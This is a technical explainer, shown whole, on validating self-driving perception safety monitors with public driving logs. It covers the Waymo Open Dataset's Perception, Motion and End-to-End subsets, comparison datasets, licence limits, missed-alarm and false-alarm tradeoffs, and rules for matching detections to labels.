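# Using large driving logs such as the Waymo Open Dataset to validate safety monitors for self-driving vehicles

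## Safety monitors, driving logs and what validation means

A safety monitor is software that runs beside a self-driving vehicle's driving system and raises an alarm when the vehicle's perception of the road, or its plan for the next few seconds, may be unsafe. Researchers often test these monitors on driving logs, which are time-stamped recordings of a vehicle's sensor data and motion. The Waymo Open Dataset, from the American robotaxi company Waymo, is a large public collection of such logs; others include nuScenes, KITTI and BDD100K. Validating a monitor means gathering evidence, before anyone depends on it, that it will catch enough dangerous errors, with few enough false alarms, on the roads where the vehicle will drive.

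A detector is the trained model that finds vehicles, pedestrians and other objects in a self-driving vehicle's sensor data. It may detect a parked van and the traffic around it but miss a pedestrian stepping into the road from behind the van. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), a paper on monitoring one such detector, calls this kind of failure silent because the planning software gets no indication that an object is missing from the list of detected objects. The detector's confidence scores are little help, since each score belongs to a detection and a missed pedestrian may have none. In *TRIM*'s tests, the highest score in a frame did worse than chance at identifying frames with missed objects, probably because those frames tend to be crowded and a crowded frame usually contains at least one object with a high score.

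Researchers can test a safety monitor by taking thousands of recorded frames in which people have marked every pedestrian, finding the pedestrians the car's detector missed, and counting how often the monitor raised an alarm for them. This count can't show for certain whether the monitor will raise an alarm in a street scene that hasn't happened yet. How useful the count is depends on how closely the recorded frames resemble future ones, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

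### One frame, from sensors to steering

A frame is the data the sensors gather at one moment. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the company's account of what each sensor contributes. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points, which supplies the geometry. Cameras supply colour and text, such as the colour of a traffic light or the wording of a sign. Radar measures velocity and works through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view.

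The detector turns these data into a list of objects, each with a position, a size, a class such as "pedestrian" and usually a confidence score. Tracking software links the objects from frame to frame. For example, it links a box to another that appears half a metre to the left a moment later, and treats them as one person walking left. Prediction software estimates where each tracked object will go. The planner picks a trajectory that stays clear of the predicted paths, and the controller converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. In the example of the pedestrian behind the van, the detector misses the pedestrian, so the later stages work normally but have no pedestrian to track, and the planner treats the lane as empty.

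Errors can also arise after the sensors detect an object. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly changed its classification between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and discarded the object's tracking history each time. It therefore kept predicting that the object would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane, and did not place it fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

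Newer systems separate the stages less sharply. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. The model still outputs explicit objects and road features alongside its internal numerical representations, partly so that other software can check the results while the car is driving. A system that went straight from pixels to steering commands would give a monitor far fewer intermediate results to check.

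### Where a monitor sits and what an alarm does

Monitors read from this chain at different points, which greatly affects what they can catch. Some read the raw input. *SelfOracle*, one of the comparison monitors in *EvoEye* (2026), uses its error in reconstructing the input as a sign of trouble ahead. Others read the detector's internals. The monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues summarises the network's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its answer.

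A third kind of monitor checks the object list. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) run one detector on camera data and another on lidar data, and compute a zone around the car from its speed, steering angle and dimensions. The monitor flags the perception as invalid if the two detectors' object lists differ by more than set limits inside that zone. The pedestrian behind the van would trigger this check if only one detector found the pedestrian. If both missed, the lists would agree and the monitor would not flag the error. Aslam and colleagues tested this on a model car in a laboratory, so their results demonstrate the mechanism but give no error rate for real streets.

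Later in the pipeline, a monitor can check the plan. Time to collision, a standard measure that *EvoEye* uses as a comparison, estimates risk from the relative positions and velocities of surrounding vehicles. Waymo runs a separate onboard validation layer that checks every trajectory the driving system proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws. Such checks catch bad plans made from accurate information, but if they use the same object list as the planner, they also miss any pedestrian missing from that list.

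*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) mentions switching to a fail-safe mode or handing over to a human operator when a monitor raises an alarm. Aslam and colleagues point out that a fail-safe response such as an emergency stop is not always safe, for instance at high speed on a motorway, and that a car without a driver has nobody to hand over to. They argue for "fail-operational" designs, in which the car keeps driving by other means until it can reach a safe state. In one such design, described in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), the car switches from AI perception to a simpler, deterministic non-AI system when the monitor flags objects unlike those in the training data. NVIDIA describes a related arrangement in its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a classical safety stack runs in parallel with the AI that does the core driving.

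### Four outcomes and what the errors cost

On any frame, the detector either makes an error or doesn't, and the monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes. Yatbaz and colleagues used a test set of 6,019 frames from nuScenes. In 918 of them, the detector missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead of the car. At the default threshold, their best monitor raised an alarm on 66.1% of those frames and on 37.0% of the rest. That is roughly 607 errors caught, 311 errors missed, 1,887 false alarms and 3,214 frames with neither an error nor an alarm.

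| | Detector missed an object (918 frames) | Detector missed nothing (5,101 frames) |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor raises an alarm** | Correct alarm: 607 | False alarm: 1,887 |
| **Monitor stays silent** | Missed alarm: 311 | Correct silence: 3,214 |

The 311 missed alarms are the obvious danger, because in those frames the car's perception is wrong and the monitor gives no warning. The false alarms are also a problem. People labelled two frames per second, so a false alarm rate of 37% means a needless alarm about every 1.4 seconds of error-free driving, which is too often for any vehicle to brake each time. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

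Needless braking has hurt people. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), a summary from the US road-safety regulator, covers 258 vehicles of the robotaxi company Zoox and finds that they contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox said in its recall notice that the software may have wrongly anticipated a collision and braked harder than necessary. The braking came from the driving system itself rather than a separate monitor, but a monitor that could apply the brakes would create the same hazard.

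Measures to prevent false alarms can also delay the response to a real hazard. Uber's engineers worried that the car would make extreme manoeuvres for hazards that did not exist, so they built in a one-second delay between recognising an emergency and acting on it. In the Tempe crash, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it. The system did not alert the human operator when the delay began.

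Most monitors produce a score, and an engineer sets the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms. Pushed to catch 95% of the error frames, the same monitor raised an alarm on 75.9% of the error-free ones. The right setting depends on what each mistake costs, as a second monitor from the same paper illustrates. It looks at one frame at a time instead of a short sequence, and at the default threshold it caught about 68 more error frames in exchange for about 525 more false alarms. At those settings, the single-frame monitor is the better buy only if one missed alarm is worse than about eight false ones. (The figures are averages over three training runs that differed a lot, so the ratio is rough.)

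### Three things a monitor can watch for

So far, "error" has meant a mistake by the detector, but many monitors look for something else and treat it as a warning sign. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they look for.

A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed to drive in. The draft UN regulation summarised in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires manufacturers to describe the geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic. Some limits are easy to check with a rule. For example, Uber's software would engage only on routes the company had mapped. Uber also banned driving in heavy rain or snow, but left the operator to judge when the ban applied. Other limits can be enforced only if the vehicle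 perceives its surroundings correctly. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** This kind of monitor compares incoming data with the detector's training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution.

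Some safety monitors look for signs that the detector is wrong on the current frame, whatever the conditions. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to predict directly whether the detector has missed a person.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe to distinguish three kinds of input a safety monitor might need to detect. The first is a sign from outside the detector's operational design domain, such as a Chinese sign. The second is a rare European sign, which is within the domain but appears in so few training images that the model may never have learned it. The third is a sign that has enough training images but that the model still gets wrong because of how its developers tuned the training.

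Inputs outside the specified operating conditions, inputs unlike the training data and inputs the model gets wrong can be largely different sets. Dario and colleagues measured this in aviation rather than driving, using a detector that finds runways for landing aircraft. When they added medium-strength artificial fog to the test images, the detector erred on 26% of them. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs flagged 79% of the foggy images, but the detector had found the runway correctly in three quarters of those it flagged. A second monitor, which uses the detector's internal features, raised far fewer false alarms but caught only about a fifth of the errors. About 36% of the images in the public training set also fell outside the operating conditions that the researchers had specified, so a model trained on the whole set would have learned from many images of kinds it was not meant to handle.

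The pedestrian behind the van is the opposite case from the foggy runway. If the day is clear, the street is mapped and the training data include thousands of parked vans, a monitor for operating conditions and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs could both raise no alarm and each be correct by its own standard. A monitor's score on recognising fog is therefore weak evidence of whether it will detect a missed person.

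### Why researchers test on recordings

The first global UN rules for driverless systems, adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Each method has limits as a test of a monitor. Antonante and colleagues note that a statistical case based on road miles alone would take billions of miles and would have to start again with every software update. They also note that nobody can list every scenario in advance, and that building a lifelike simulator is itself an unsolved problem.

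Driving logs capture real lighting, sensor noise and partly hidden pedestrians. The better logs also include labels, which are recorded correct answers such as a 3D box around each car. A monitor doesn't have these labels on the road, but researchers can use them afterwards to establish which frames contained an error. They can also run ten versions of a monitor on the same frames without anyone getting hurt when one fails, and other teams can run rival monitors on those frames and compare scores.

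The basic operation is replay, which means feeding recorded sensor data to software whose outputs cannot change what happens next in the recording. The NTSB's investigators used this kind of playback to reconstruct the Tempe crash. They saw the classification flip back and forth for seconds before the impact, and Dario and colleagues list such label flips among the signs a monitor can use. Replaying many hours of uneventful driving can show whether a check for flips would also go off every few minutes in ordinary traffic.

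Replaying a driving log cannot show what effect a monitor's alarm would have had. Waymo compares replay to stepping into a video in which the traffic moves but does not react to the car. If the monitor signals the car to brake, the car in the log still drives on as recorded, so the driver behind never has to react.

The other weakness is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which the data were recorded and those in which the system is used. Hodge and colleagues define one common type, covariate shift, as a change in the distribution of sensor inputs, *p*(*x*), while the relation of the correct label to the input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. Their example is a camera model trained by day and used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian doesn't change, but the images have different brightness and contrast. A vibrating sensor mount or more fog than the designers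 expected can have the same effect. The choice of what to record can also cause covariate shift, since some dangerous situations are too costly or too risky to collect.

"Coverage" has two unrelated meanings here. Scenario coverage is the extent to which a log includes the situations a vehicle will meet, such as snow, night, roadworks and children running. Statistical coverage is how often a stated bound holds. If *e* is the error in a predicted position and *b* is the bound, 90% statistical coverage means that *P*(*e* ≤ *b*) ≥ 0.9.

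A safety monitor's bound can have high statistical coverage and still fail in the situations that matter most. For example, in a log of 1,000 frames, 50 of them in snow, a bound that fails on every snowy frame and 40 others still holds on 910 frames, or 91%, which satisfies the 90% requirement. Removing the snowy frames raises the figure to almost 96%, although the monitor is no better and the log now contains no evidence about snow.

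## What the public driving datasets contain

A driving log contains only what a company recorded and chose to release, so it may have no snow, cyclists or night driving. Waymo first published its Open Dataset in 2019, and by March 2025 more than 4,000 academic papers had cited it or used it as a benchmark, according to Waymo (2025). The name covers three datasets. Perception has sensor recordings with labelled objects, Motion has the paths of road users on a map, and End-to-End Driving has camera video of unusual situations. Only Perception is well suited to testing whether a monitor detects that the vehicle has missed a pedestrian, so a claim that a monitor was tested "on Waymo" is hard to interpret unless it names the dataset.

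### Perception: sensor data with labels made by people

Waymo lists 2,030 Perception segments, each 20 seconds long at ten frames per second. Every frame has images from five cameras and point clouds from five lidars, a mid-range one on top of the car and four short-range ones around it. The segments contain no radar data, so a monitor that relies on radar can't run on them. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset, gives viewing angles for the forward and side cameras that together cover about 230 degrees, so anything directly behind the car appears only in the lidar data. A monitor that compares camera detections with lidar detections can run on these segments for the road ahead.

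Waymo also truncated the lidar data before releasing it. According to Waymo's *Perception*, which documents the format, the range is limited to 75 metres for the top lidar and 20 metres for the others. The 3D labels stop at 75 metres too, a distance that a car at 108 km/h covers in 2.5 seconds. The dataset is therefore much better for testing monitors on city streets than on motorways, where a useful warning often has to come earlier.

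Sun and colleagues report with 99.7% confidence that the timing error between cameras and lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset is at most about 7 milliseconds. A fast car moves only about 20 centimetres in that time, so poor timing would not explain a one-metre difference between where the two sensors place a pedestrian. The dataset also records each lidar return's elongation, which is how much longer the returning pulse is than normal. The team's experiments suggest that a weak, highly elongated return usually comes from dust, fog or rain, and a monitor could use this to ignore false obstacles.

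Trained labellers drew 3D boxes around vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, then reviewed them. Each box records the object's centre, dimensions and heading, and an ID that stays the same from frame to frame. Researchers can use the ID to tell whether a detector missed a pedestrian for a tenth of a second or for three seconds. Labellers drew separate 2D boxes on the camera images instead of projecting the 3D boxes onto them. The 2D boxes cover only the visible part of an object. If a van half hides a pedestrian, the 2D box might contain just the head and shoulders, while the 3D box encloses the whole body.

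The Waymo Open Dataset has 12.6 million 3D boxes, divided very unevenly between classes. Sun and colleagues counted 6.1 million for vehicles, 3.2 million for signs, 2.8 million for pedestrians and only 67,000 for cyclists. The cyclist boxes come from 620 tracks, so an average cyclist appears in about 108 frames, or 11 seconds of driving. If the cyclists are spread evenly across the dataset, the validation set has little more than a hundred of them, and a monitor's score for missed cyclists depends on those few riders, however many frames they appear in.

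Only the four classes have 3D boxes. Labellers also assigned individual lidar points to 23 classes, including construction cones, at two frames per second. They outlined 28 classes, including animals, in 100,000 camera images. A researcher could use these labels to test whether a monitor detects a missed cone, but would first have to decide which points make up one cone. Some areas, such as the opposite side of a highway, have no labels. Waymo flags the lidar points in these "No Label Zones", and a fair test has to exclude them because there are no labels to check an alarm against.

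Published sizes for the Perception Dataset differ because Waymo kept adding to it. Sun and colleagues describe 1,000 segments for training and validation and 150 for testing, about 6.4 hours in all. The version history from Waymo shows a further 800 segments in 2020, meant for research on adapting models to new conditions, and 80 more in 2022 for a camera-only competition. That makes 2,030. (Waymo's total of 390,000 frames fits 1,950 segments, so it probably dates from before the last addition.)

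Only 1,200 of these segments have 3D labels, and Waymo withholds the labels of the test segments. That leaves little more than the original 1,000, or about 5.6 hours of driving. The standard split puts 798 of the original 1,000 in the training set and 202 in the validation set. A team that trains its monitor on the training set and tests it on the validation set has 67 minutes of test driving, less than eight of them at night.

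The original segments come from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. None come from Dallas, where, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone can now hail a Waymo car. Waymo added maps in 2023, but py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset*, the documentation for a library that reads driving data, lists no traffic-light data for the Perception Dataset. To check whether a car obeyed a red light, a monitor would have to read the signal from the images, or the researcher would have to use the Motion Dataset.

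### Motion: tracks and maps with labels made by a model

The Motion Dataset is about fifty times as long, with 103,354 segments and 574 hours from six American cities. It gives the position, size, speed and heading of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists around the car ten times a second. It also maps lanes, crosswalks and stop signs, and records the state of the traffic signals. A monitor that checks a driving rule, such as giving way at a crosswalk, may need no other data. Researchers should note which version they use, because Waymo improved the time alignment of the traffic-light data in October 2024, and a check for cars entering a junction on red could give different results before and after that change.

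Motion contains much less data that a sensor-based monitor can use. According to Waymo's *Motion*, the company cuts the segments into nine-second windows, with one second of history and eight of future, and supplies lidar data only for the first second. It replaces camera images with embeddings, sets of numbers that a neural network computed from the images, so nobody can run an ordinary camera detector on them or look at the scene to see what set off an alarm.

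Waymo selected the Motion segments by searching a far larger archive for particular events, rather than at random. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) explain that vehicles mostly drive straight at constant speed, which teaches a prediction model very little. They used database queries to find events such as merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, close passes and sharp accelerations. One query, for instance, looked for two road users who crossed paths within a given time of each other. They placed the interaction near the middle of each 20-second segment. This makes Motion well suited to testing how a monitor behaves in difficult traffic, but poorly suited to estimating how many alarms per hour a passenger would experience on an ordinary drive.

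Ettinger and colleagues judged that labelling this much data by hand would cost too much, so a model drew the boxes. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which first detects objects in the lidar data and links them into tracks. It then refines the boxes in each track using all the data about that object, including data recorded later. For a parked van, it merges the points from every frame and fits one box to them, so a view of the van's side can correct a box first drawn when only the rear was visible. For a moving object, it draws a new box in each frame, using the frames on either side. A detector in a moving car can't do this because it has no future frames.

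On selected segments of Waymo data, Qi and colleagues found that their automatic labels matched or slightly beat human ones. *DetZero* (2023), which presents a later automatic labeller, explains that the people in the study relabelled single frames, while the released labels used as the standard drew on several frames, so the comparison favoured the model. *DetZero*'s own system labelled fewer pedestrians than people did, and those it missed included hard cases far from the car.

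This makes Motion boxes a risky standard for judging a perception monitor. If the labelling model and the detector both miss a distant pedestrian, the test records no detector error and counts a correct alarm from the monitor as false. Waymo trained the labelling model on the Perception Dataset, so a detector trained on the same data may well make some of the same mistakes.

### End-to-End Driving: rare situations on camera

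The End-to-End Driving Dataset contains 360-degree video from eight cameras, the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a route instruction to go left, right or straight. It has no lidar data or object boxes, so researchers can't use it to count missed objects. It is better suited to testing monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, which should raise more alarms on this dataset than in ordinary traffic, but the extra cameras could account for part of any difference in alarm rates from the Perception Dataset.

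Waymo's examples of rare situations include construction zones during marathons, pedestrians falling off scooters and unexpected obstacles on freeways. In *WOD-E2E*, the paper that describes the dataset, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) say such situations occur with a frequency of less than 0.03% in daily driving. They tested their selection method on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of what the filters had found, so slightly more than 0.03% of the miles passed the whole selection process. That figure covers all kinds of events together, so any one kind, such as a pedestrian falling off a scooter, must be far rarer.

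Most of the filters used to select scenes relied on labels from Waymo's own detection, tracking and prediction models. A filter for pedestrians stepping into the road can't select a scene if those models missed the pedestrian. The dataset may therefore have too few of the scenes that would be most useful for testing a monitor for missed objects, although Waymo also picked some scenes by hand and searched for others with Google's Gemini model.

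The most unusual labels in this dataset are human ratings of driving plans. In each of the 479 validation segments, labellers chose the moment when the car had to make an important decision. Software proposed paths for the next five seconds, and trained raters selected three and scored each from 0 to 10. They deducted two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficient driving. They could deduct more when several faults occurred together. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum score for a safe and feasible path.

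This gives about 1,400 rated plans, which a researcher could use to test whether a plan monitor flags the bad ones without flagging the good ones. A low rating doesn't always mean danger, because a plan can also lose points for breaking a traffic law or for hesitating. A monitor that checks only for collisions could correctly raise no alarm for such a plan. As in any replay, the recorded traffic couldn't react to the rated plans.

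Published counts for this dataset disagree too. Waymo announced 5,000 segments in March 2025 and still gives that figure in its overview, while Xu and colleagues give 4,021. The smaller figure matches the downloadable data, which has 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. The 5,000 was probably a round number from before Waymo had finished the release. Xu and colleagues also give a total of about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of 20 seconds would last 22 hours, or about 19 counting only the 12 seconds that Waymo released of each test segment.

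### Withheld answers and unmarked drivers

Waymo does not release the correct answers for its test sets. Under its 2025 competition rules, a team runs its model on the test data and uploads the results for scoring, at most three times every 30 days for some tasks and six for others. In *Challenges*, Waymo announces no formal competitions for 2026 but keeps the leaderboards open.

Withholding the test labels stops people from tuning a detector to them, but it does little to help validate monitors. The leaderboards score tasks such as detection and tracking, not alarms, and a single score for a whole test set doesn't show which frames contained errors. Researchers therefore usually have to test their monitors on the validation set. If they have already used that set to choose between detectors or to pick an alarm threshold, the monitor's score will probably be too high.

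All three Waymo datasets mix human and autonomous driving without marking which is which. Hard braking might show that the software perceived a hazard late, but only if the software was driving, and researchers can't tell whether it was. They also can't find the moments when a human took over from the system and check whether their monitor would have raised an alarm a few seconds earlier, which would be one of the most natural tests.

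*PAVE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists nuScenes as having the same problem, while KITTI contains only human driving. The PAVE dataset marks each frame as human or autonomous driving and has 140 hours from production cars, including Tesla, NIO and XPeng models, in seven cities in China and the United States. Its "autonomous" label includes driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise. The cars carried four cameras and no lidar, so the dataset can't replace Waymo's for a monitor that needs 3D points.

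### Other datasets

*CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) presents a public driving dataset and lists the hours and locations of the best-known others. The table combines these figures with details from other sources and includes Waymo's Perception Dataset for comparison.

| Dataset | Hours | Places | Sensors | Recordings and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Perception | 11.3, about half with public 3D labels | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | 20 s segments; 3D boxes at 10 frames per second |
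| KITTI | 6 raw, 1.5 in the benchmark | Karlsruhe | 4 cameras, 1 lidar | 15,000 labelled lidar frames |
| nuScenes | 5.6 | Boston, Singapore | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars | 20 s scenes; 3D boxes at 2 frames per second |
| Argoverse 2 (Sensor) | 4.2 to 5.6 | Six US cities | Surround cameras, front stereo pair, lidar | 1,000 logs of 15 to 20 s |
| BDD100K | 1,111 | New York, San Francisco Bay Area, other US regions | Front camera | 100,000 clips of about 40 s |
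| nuPlan | 1,200 | Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Singapore | Several sensors, including a front camera | More than 30 types of driving scenario |
| NVIDIA Physical AI | 1,727 | 25 countries, over 2,500 cities | 7 cameras, 1 lidar, 10 radars | 20 s clips; no object classes as of October 2026 |
| CROWD | 36,204 | 238 countries and territories | Dashcam | Links to online videos; boxes drawn by a model |

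The datasets with the most hours have the fewest labels that a monitor test can use. KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Perception have only a few hours each, largely because people had to draw the bounding boxes. Their label rates also affect which detector failures a test can catch. nuScenes has two labelled frames per second, so a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about seven metres between labels. If the detector loses a pedestrian for 0.3 seconds, the whole lapse can fall between two labelled frames and go uncounted. Waymo Perception has ten labelled frames per second, so the same lapse would show up in about three of them.

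NVIDIA's dataset, released in 2025, is the largest here that combines cameras, lidar and radar. *ReDrive* (2026) reports that it has 306,152 clips. It covers a far wider range of countries and weather than Waymo's. But *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), a comparison of urban driving datasets, gives no count of object classes for it because none were available at the time of writing, so anyone who wants to count missed pedestrians must first label the pedestrians. NVIDIA's *CASCADE* adds descriptions of road users, traffic controls, actions and the causal links among them to somewhat more than 2,000 clips, less than 1% of the total.

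CROWD is larger still, with 107,407 stretches of ordinary driving that Alam and colleagues selected from YouTube dashcam videos, leaving out crashes. They supply bounding boxes from an automatic detector but warn against treating them as checked labels. Researchers can't use such data to measure how many errors a monitor catches, but they can measure how often a camera-based monitor raises an alarm during uneventful driving in cities such as Lagos and Lima.

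*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) uses multi-camera recordings from 28 countries by the company NATIX, which has made 100 hours public and plans to release more than 2,000. In September 2026, Motional (2026) released nuReasoning, a dataset of rare situations for teaching driving models to reason. Public datasets still contain almost no recordings from some types of vehicle. *Towards Safer Cities* lists two recent datasets for trucks but found no large public one for city buses, so anyone validating a safety monitor for a bus would have to use recordings from vehicles with different sensor positions and blind spots.

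*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team can collect evidence for a safety case under ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI safety in road vehicles. The team first lists what the data must contain, such as a minimum number of distinct objects, a given distance driven in each country, and certain weather and lighting. It links each requirement to a safety goal and then plans the drives. The public logs weren't collected this way, but a team can still write a list of requirements and check a log against it. Waymo Perception, for example, has too few cyclists to meet a requirement for 1,000 different ones.

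### What the licences allow

Most of these datasets are easy to obtain, though there may be limits on how they can be used. In March 2026, Alam and colleagues confirmed that KITTI, nuScenes, nuPlan, BDD100K, Argoverse 2, Waymo Perception and NVIDIA's data were publicly accessible through open download, registration or acceptance of a licence.

NVIDIA describes the terms for its driving data inconsistently. Its *Which open AV datasets are the largest available for training self-driving models* presents the data as open to commercial and non-commercial research. The agreement in NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, a version of the same data, permits use only for a company's internal development of automated vehicles with NVIDIA technology. The *CASCADE* page describes its annotations as licensed for non-commercial research. A carmaker would need to establish which terms apply before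 tuning a monitor on this data.

Waymo's terms are clearer and stricter. Its overview restricts the data to research and rules out "evaluation of any real-life performance of any vehicle". Waymo also states there that the dataset doesn't reflect the full capabilities of its systems and is only a fraction of the data it trains them on. If a researcher trains a detector on this data and finds that a monitor catches 70% of the detector's errors, the result applies only to that detector and monitor, and doesn't measure how often Waymo's robotaxis make mistakes or how well the company's own checks catch them.

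The March 2025 licence allows research, teaching, publication and personal experiments, including benchmarks for a research paper. It forbids using the data, or a model trained or refined on it, to operate a vehicle or help operate one. A monitor that runs in a car and raises alarms about the car's perception would clearly be helping to operate it. The ban covers any vehicle, so it would apply even to a university's test car. Researchers may share the weights of a monitor trained on the data, but whoever receives them must accept the same restrictions.

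The licence is less clear about monitors whose rules engineers write by hand, using Waymo's logs only to choose the threshold for raising an alarm. Under the licence, software with parameters tuned on the data counts as derived from it, but the ban on use in vehicles lists only the dataset itself, models trained or refined on it, and their weights. Engineers would need to ask a lawyer whether the ban covers a single threshold, or ask Waymo, which invites requests for commercial licences.

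Without such a licence, a manufacturer that wants to use a published monitor has to retrain it on its own recordings and use them to set the alarm threshold. It then has to measure the missed alarms and false alarms again, because the paper's results are for a version it is not allowed to install.

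## How a recording is turned into a test of a monitor

Carmakers using their own recordings and universities using Waymo's test monitors in much the same way. They compare the monitor's alarms with the detector's errors, which they find by checking the detector's output against the labels. Most steps in this comparison involve a choice that can change the monitor's score, and some choices can make a good monitor look worse than a poor one.

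### Freezing the detector and replaying the frames

Researchers first fix the detector's weights and settings for the whole test. A retrained detector makes different mistakes, so the same monitor may no longer suit it. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, stress that a monitor's score applies only to one model in one set of operating conditions. If a software update replaces the detector, the monitor's old test results are no longer reliable.

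The researchers then replay each segment in time order. For every frame, they store the detections and the monitor's inputs, such as camera images, lidar points or the detector's internal activations. If a monitor uses several frames, they must not give it later frames, which a moving car wouldn't have, or carry anything over from an unrelated segment. Yatbaz and colleagues fill the missing history with zeros at the start of each nuScenes scene, so their four-frame monitor has an incomplete history for the first 1.5 seconds of every 20-second scene. A car would have this handicap only in the first moments after starting up.

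The researchers also have to choose the confidence score above which a detection counts. Yatbaz and colleagues accept any detection with a score above 0.1. If the planner in a real car ignored everything below 0.3, the test would count a pedestrian detected with a score of 0.2 as found, even though the planner would disregard that pedestrian.

### Matching detections to labels

A detection almost never matches a label exactly, so researchers need a rule for deciding when the two refer to the same object. A common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. In their Waymo experiments, Sun and colleagues require an IoU of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians, and pair the boxes to maximise total overlap. Yatbaz and colleagues instead follow the nuScenes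 convention of measuring the distance between box centres on the ground, and accept a detection of the right class if its centre is within 3 metres of the label's.

Suppose people have labelled two pedestrians in a frame, one on a crossing and one stepping out from behind a parked van. Each label is a box 0.9 metres long. The detector finds the pedestrian on the crossing but places its box 0.4 metres too far forward. It misses the pedestrian by the van and mistakes a parking meter 2.5 metres away for a person.

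| Labelled pedestrian | Nearest detection | IoU of at least 0.5 | Centres within 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the crossing | 0.4 m away, IoU 0.38 | Missed | Found |
| By the van | 2.5 m away, IoU 0 | Missed | Found |

The detector missed one pedestrian, but the overlap rule gives two misses and the distance rule gives none. If the monitor raises an alarm on this frame, the alarm counts as correct under the overlap rule and false under the distance rule.

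The overlap rule is especially strict for small objects. Shifting a box by a third of its length reduces the IoU to 0.5, and that shift is 1.5 metres for a 4.5-metre car but only 30 centimetres for a pedestrian. The distance rule allows such shifts but can count a detection of something else nearby as a match. Yatbaz and colleagues tried distance limits from 1 to 4 metres and found that their monitor's results depended on the limit.

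*Risk Ranked Recall* (Bansal, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses a third rule, designed for collision avoidance. It divides the overlap by the size of the labelled box alone, so a detection counts if it covers enough of the object, however large the detected box is. One box drawn around two people standing close together counts as finding both, which is reasonable if the car only has to avoid them. The rule ignores the object's class for the same reason. A detector could do well under this rule by drawing very large boxes everywhere, so researchers also need to measure how many of its detections are wrong.

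Sun and colleagues class a 3D label as hard if it contains five lidar points or fewer or if the labeller judged it hard, and they drop labels with no lidar points from the comparison. So if the van hides the pedestrian from the lidar completely, failing to detect the pedestrian doesn't count as a miss. This is fair to a lidar detector, but a camera might have captured the pedestrian's head above the bonnet, and the pedestrian is in the same danger whether or not the test counts the miss.

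### Deciding which misses matter

After matching, researchers mark each frame or object as correct or as an error. Guerin and colleagues mark a frame as an error if the detector missed an object or reported one that wasn't there. Yatbaz and colleagues count only missed objects as errors.

Marking a frame as an error for any missed object would make the test nearly useless on busy streets. If a detector misses each object independently with a probability of 5% and a frame contains 30 objects, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A monitor that raised an alarm on every such frame would therefore be correct about 79% of the time, even though most of the missed objects would be distant parked cars.

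Researchers therefore filter the labels for relevance. Yatbaz and colleagues keep only road users up to 50 metres ahead of the car and within 5.5 metres to either side. This simple filter leaves out a child 8 metres to the side who is running towards the road at 3 metres per second and could be in front of the car in under three seconds. If the detector misses a truck 60 metres ahead and the monitor raises an alarm, the researchers count that alarm as false because the truck is outside the filter's range.

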